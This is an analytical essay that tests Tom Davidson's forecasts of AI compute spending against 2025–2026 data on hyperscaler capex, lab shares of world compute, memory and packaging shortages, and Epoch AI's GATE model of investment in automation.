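Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Much of the debt was in place in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply, and annualized revenue didn't pass $47 billion until May. A forecaster who tied spending to revenue already earned would have ruled out the plan.

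The lenders also had recent revenue growth to consider. Anthropic's revenue had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and anyone who expected the same growth for another year would have judged $50 billion quite affordable. So spending seems to follow expected revenue, and expectations depend heavily on recent growth. Spending also raises revenue, because a lab that is short of compute can't serve all its customers until it buys more. The added revenue then helps to justify the next purchase.

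Spending that depends on expectations can also fall before revenue does. On October 30, after the third-quarter results, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a day. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the drop partly to worry about capex and a poor forecast from Intel. However, the hyperscalers barely changed their plans. Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure by $5 billion, but this was because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

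### World growth against Davidson's 22%

Davidson expected world spending on compute to grow at a continuous rate of 22% a year after wake-up, and said anything above 40% would surprise him. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, so spending on the chips has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49), or a continuous rate of about 52%. Hyperscaler capex, which is taken from company accounts rather than estimates of chip sales, has grown at almost exactly the same rate.

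The 22% figure was for chip production as a whole, which AI chips can outgrow while they displace other kinds, so their faster growth does not refute it. If AI chips started at Davidson's figure of $20 billion and grew 52% a year, while the industry started at his $550 billion and grew 22%, AI chips would become the entire industry in about 11 years. The actual time is shorter because AI chip sales rose about sixfold in 2023, which used up roughly half of that room for growth. Even so, AI chips could keep growing at their present pace until nearly the end of the decade without total production growing faster than Davidson expected.

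Davidson's forecast also leaves out prices, which makes the comparison even harder. Compute has become cheaper overall, but Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63%. Part of that rise is probably because newer chips carry more memory, and part is because memory prices have gone up. The investment bank Jefferies thinks the three remaining large memory makers have unprecedented power to raise prices, according to NewKerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

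Even so, 22% has been far too low as a forecast of growth in dollars spent on AI chips, which is how a reader might easily take it. There is not yet good evidence that growth is slowing toward that rate. Epoch AI sees signs that growth in chip sales has weakened since 2024, but these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

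Davidson's other number, the 75% growth in one run's share of world compute, fits this evidence better. Lab budgets are growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year while world spending on AI chips grows by a factor of 1.7, so the two labs' share of that spending is rising at a continuous rate of roughly 60% to 90% a year. If final training runs took a constant fraction of those budgets, their share of world compute would rise equally fast, but the fraction isn't always constant, as OpenAI's smaller run for GPT-5 shows.

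### Whether wake-up has happened

Five of the world's richest companies are now spending more than their entire operating cash flow on data centers, and Microsoft's spending is limited more by late deliveries than by unwillingness to spend. This is close to what Davidson meant by "wake-up". The wake-up probably began in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off the sixfold rise in chip sales. Growth since then has been slower and fairly steady. This resembles the pattern Davidson described, a jump followed by a long period of growth at the chip industry's pace, but growth after the jump has been faster than he described.

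But Davidson's definition requires them to raise spending as fast as they can, and some are not. The five hyperscalers still paid out $50.6 billion in dividends and buybacks in the first nine months of 2026. Amodei was openly holding back on spending as late as February. Lenders wanted Broadcom's backing before they would risk most of their money on Anthropic, and shareholders sold when they saw how much companies were spending. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole market for generative AI was approaching $200 billion a year in August. Davidson's 6% of tasks would be worth about $3 trillion, although his threshold is based on capability, not revenue.

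Large technology companies have mostly woken up to AI's value, and their financiers partly have. It is less clear how far governments have. Davidson expected governments and their militaries to spend heavily too, but nearly all the money traced here is private. Spending could jump again if governments began buying compute on the scale of a defense budget and the chip industry could supply it.

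## How large a share of world output could go to AI compute

In Davidson's forecast, spending on the largest training run grows more slowly once that run uses the largest share of the world's chips that a single run can. Further growth depends on how fast factories can make more chips, and eventually on the share of world income spent on them.

### The share that one run can use

Davidson thinks a single training run could realistically use about 10% of the computation that all the world's chips can do in a year. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a run that uses 30% of the world's compute for four months. Davidson considers this somewhat aggressive, but expects strong economic incentives to pool chips for big runs.

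To work out how much room that left, Davidson used an estimate made for him by Drew Lohn of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Lohn estimated that the world's separate graphics processors could perform about 2×10^28 FLOP in a year of running non-stop, or ten times as much if weaker processors, such as those in phones, are counted. Davidson warned that these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A tenth of them is 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute used for PaLM, so the room in 2022 was 3 to 4 OOMs. He expected it to shrink to 1 or 2 OOMs by 2030, with spending on the largest run rising 400-fold and the world's stock of chips only fivefold. A takeoff that began before 2030 would have 1 to 3 OOMs left.

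More recent figures give an answer inside that range. Training Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 28,000 H100s running for a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 16 million H100s in operation and 20 million sold, after the stock had roughly tripled during the year. The total in mid-2025 was therefore around 10 million, and Grok 4 used about 0.3% of the compute those chips could supply in a year. A run at Davidson's maximum would have been about 35 times (1.5 OOMs) larger. Any larger runs since then will have used up some of that room for growth, but no estimates exist for them.

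A training run that used close to 10% of the computing the world's AI chips can do in a year would have to be spread over several of the largest data centers. The largest known site in mid-2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Using the whole site for four months would supply only 1.5% of the computing that the chips operating at the end of 2025 could do in a year. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is only a little faster than the world's stock of chips has grown. Spreading a run over several sites is the kind of engineering problem that led Davidson to expect slower scaling than before 2018.

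### The share that one lab can use

A lab's share of the world's AI compute is much larger than the share used by any one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five labs in December 2025. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world |
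|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable ones because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers (1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.6 a year earlier). The figures for the Google and Meta labs depend on guesses about how the parent companies divide their chips among frontier models, advertising and cloud customers.

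OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and their share is rising. In Epoch's illustration of what happens if this continues, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubles in two and a half years, and passes 80% within five years (0.20 × 1.33^5 = 0.84). More recent figures suggest the world's stock is growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI reported in October that new capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the whole stock grows at that pace and the two labs still quadruple their compute each year, their share rises from 20% to 80% in about three years.

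Once the labs have most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. A single run would still fall well short of Davidson's 10%. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and final runs have taken 10% to 23% of research compute at the companies with usable figures. If two labs held 80% of the world's compute and used it in those proportions, all their final runs together would take 4% to 9% of the world total. A lab could therefore still enlarge its biggest run by moving compute away from experiments and customers, but it would give up considerable research and revenue.

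### Memory, packaging and power

An AI chip has three main parts that come from different production lines: the logic that does the arithmetic, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds it data, and the packaging that joins them. A shortage of any one delays the finished chip.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest component of AI chips in 2026. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), until the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its lines. HBM then ran short, and all three large suppliers have effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious problem over the next few years. Packaging is also still in short supply.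 TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection by the market-research firm TrendForce that TSMC's packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

The shortage affects whether AI chips can keep growing faster than Davidson's 22%, which they can do only while they displace other products. How much they can still displace varies by component. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They can get more logic by outbidding phone and laptop makers. They have almost nobody left to outbid for HBM, so memory companies have to build new lines or convert those that make ordinary memory. Conversion raises costs for everyone else because HBM takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as ordinary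 memory (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Phone and laptop costs are already rising, and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, thinks the 2027 shortage could be worse than this year's (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*).

TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. The 288 gigabytes in Nvidia's B300 chip would then cost about $8,500, up from about $3,800. Unless something else gets cheaper, some of the growth in spending that year will pay for higher prices instead of more compute. That could make dollar spending a much worse guide to compute than it has been since 2023.

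Finished chips also need data centers to run in. A gigawatt data center takes roughly two years to build, so a company that decides on one now will mostly be adding to supply in 2028 and 2029. Power is an unusual constraint because it costs little compared with the chips. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) prices a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure. Doubling the cost of the power infrastructure would raise the total by 5%. Developers will therefore pay very high prices for an earlier connection, and when they have to wait for power, it is usually because no amount of money would get them the equipment, permits or grid access sooner.

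Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and their supply sets another limit. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, gives a figure of about 700 machines by 2030, with 3.5 needed for each gigawatt of AI chips. That would allow at most 200 gigawatts, if every machine made only AI chips. The numbers are second-hand and rough, but they suggest that a shortage of equipment could stop the growth before a shortage of money does.

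### Ten percent of world output

In his draft, Davidson assumes that world spending on compute can grow faster than the economy until it reaches 10% of gross world product, about $10 trillion a year. He starts from wages, which he puts at about 60% of output. If AI comes to do the work of human brains, the world might pay a comparable share to rent the chips it runs on. He cuts the 60% to 10% because running AI has other costs, and because the world may pay less for AI labour than it now pays people, for instance if physical inputs limit what the extra thinking can produce.

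The draft also contains an older figure of 30%. The question "Why 30%?" comes right after the 10% cap, and a footnote multiplies 30% by the 10% limit on one run's share of AI compute spending, so that the largest run could take 3% of world output. With the newer cap, a run could take 1%, or about $1 trillion, which is still several times the limit in Bio Anchors. The argument from wages doesn't favour 10% over 30%, so the cap is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude. In most of Davidson's simulations, AI can do all cognitive tasks before spending reaches the cap.

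How far off is 10%? In May, Epoch AI expected total AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion on an annualized basis in 2026, which is almost 1% of GWP and 3% of US GDP. The time needed for a tenfold rise depends on the growth rate:

| Growth in capex | Where the rate comes from | Years from 1% to 10%, output fixed | The same, output growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times a year | Davidson's 22% continuous rate | 10.5 | 12.1 |
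| 1.7 times a year | Hyperscalers' recent growth | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 2.7 times a year | Compute keeps quadrupling | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The last row divides fourfold yearly growth in compute by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in compute per dollar. The result is how fast world capex would have to grow for OpenAI and Anthropic to keep quadrupling their compute every year if they could no longer take over chips from others.

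The table also shows that the exact cap matters little when spending grows this fast. Raising it from 10% to 30% lets growth continue for about two more years if spending grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, and about one more year at a factor of 2.7. At Davidson's slower rate, it adds five years.

Ten percent of world output would be far more than earlier investment booms reached. Vanguard, the asset manager, has charted how many percentage points, presumably of GDP, several of them added to investment. American railroads and postwar car manufacturing each peaked at around 1.3 points about five years in, and telecoms peaked at about 1.2. AI had added about 1.1 points before its fourth year. The AI figure is lower than 3% of GDP because it measures the rise from a starting level.

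Van Nieuwerburgh considers a scenario in which the United States builds 183 gigawatts by 2032, with more under way. This would cost $10.3 trillion over eight years, an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year, which he finds exceeds the country's canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecoms booms. In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, Greenstein (2026) objects to treating a scenario like this as a prediction. But the scenario is modest compared with the recent trend. If capex starts at $1 trillion in 2026 and grows 70% a year, it would total $10.3 trillion by about the end of 2029, so spreading that amount over eight years would require much slower growth.

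War is the precedent for higher shares. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than a third of its GDP on the military. The government did this for a few years, using taxes, forced savings and rationing. Private investors have never spent close to that share. If American companies kept funding most AI capex, a tenfold rise would take it to something like 30% of US GDP, so a world share of 10% probably requires other countries to invest heavily or governments to intervene.

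### What full automation would be worth

All of these projections extend a growth rate up to an assumed ceiling. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. In GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model of the world economy, investment buys chips and research, which add to effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, on a curve adapted from Davidson's, and lets the economy run more "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do. Output rises, and part of the increase goes back into compute. An imaginary planner who knows all this chooses each year's investment to give a representative household the most valuable consumption over time.

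The planner can't buy unlimited chips at today's price. GATE includes an adjustment cost, which raises the price when the stock of compute expands quickly. Rearranged, the paper's formula for the price of new compute relative to its normal price is

price multiple = ((a·x + 1)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

where x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, a sets how strongly haste matters, and χ sets how steeply the cost climbs. The paper considers values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. Take a = 1 and χ = 3 as an illustration. Adding as much compute as already exists then costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding twice as much costs 4.3 times. The planner also loses about 30% of the stock each year to wear and obsolescence.

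Even so, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner's optimal investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of GWP. The world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, so if AI can eventually do all of their work, reaching that point even a year or two sooner is worth tens of trillions of dollars. This justifies heavy investment long before AI earns anything. The optimum barely changed when Potlogea and Ho made the planner ignore most of the benefits that AI research brings to others. It fell to about 15% of GWP when they also assumed a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks.

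Actual capex in 2025 was under half a percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons, including fear of regulation or special taxes, the unknown cost of robots for physical work, and conformism, and they concede that investors may see something wrong with the model. They still take the gap as some evidence that the world was investing too little, but it is weak evidence. The whole semiconductor industry had revenue of about $550 billion a year when Davidson wrote, and no industry of that size could put $25 trillion to use within a year, even if much of the money went into new factories. The adjustment costs in GATE must be far too low at that scale. The model is more useful for showing how strong the incentive to invest would be. Someone who really expected full automation would want to spend many times what anyone spends now, and would not wait for revenue.

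Two reviewers of Epoch's GATE model criticized it for different reasons. The economist Ben Golub objected that GATE fixes how far people and AI complement each other, although this would surely change as AI moved from routine tasks to supervising others. He also called some of its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial, and pointed out that a market may invest more or less than a planner would. Companies may invest too little because they don't receive all the benefits of their research, or too much because they don't bear all the risks and are racing for monopoly profits. Ryan Greenblatt thought the results were too conservative, since even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. In *Comments from Ryan*, he argues that GATE in effect leaves out superhuman AI, including the chance that such systems would build chip factories much faster.

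### Whether automation would raise the ceiling

Epoch AI concluded in May that growth in frontier compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Epoch thinks capex could keep more than doubling every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

AI might raise world output substantially even when it automates only a minority of tasks. In a simple calculation by Davidson, AI automates 20% of cognitive tasks and the people who did them move to the other 80%. Each remaining task then gets 25% more labour, and once capital has caught up, output rises by 25%, or about $20 trillion a year. He thinks the gain could be half that, since not all labour is cognitive, or double, since AI may do the automated tasks better and in greater volume. In the GATE model, world growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only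 30% of tasks. With extra frictions added, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

However, a bigger economy does not by itself leave much more room for capex to grow. If output grew 20% a year and capex 70%, capex would go from 1% to 10% of output in 6.6 years, instead of 4.3 with no output growth. Its share would stay constant only if the economy also grew 70% a year, which is faster than any growth in GATE's first years. The stronger part of the reply is that the share itself can rise. As AI takes over work, money that now goes to wages can go to chips, and the right ceiling moves up from 10% toward the 60% Davidson started with.

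Automation can sustain the present growth only if it arrives in time. At 70% annual growth, capex passes 3% of world output, or more than $3 trillion, about two years after it passes 1%. At that level, chips that lose 30% of their value a year would have to earn around $1 trillion annually just to cover depreciation on a single year's purchases. Investors might fund this spending on expectations for a while, as they have so far, but AI would need to be doing a noticeable share of the world's work fairly soon afterwards.

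If capex stays flat, compute will grow more slowly but won't stop growing. The computing power added each year would still rise by about 49%, as long as chips keep improving at their recent pace. Labs could also keep training new models on the chips they already had, and they would have more reason to look for software improvements that reduce the compute they need.
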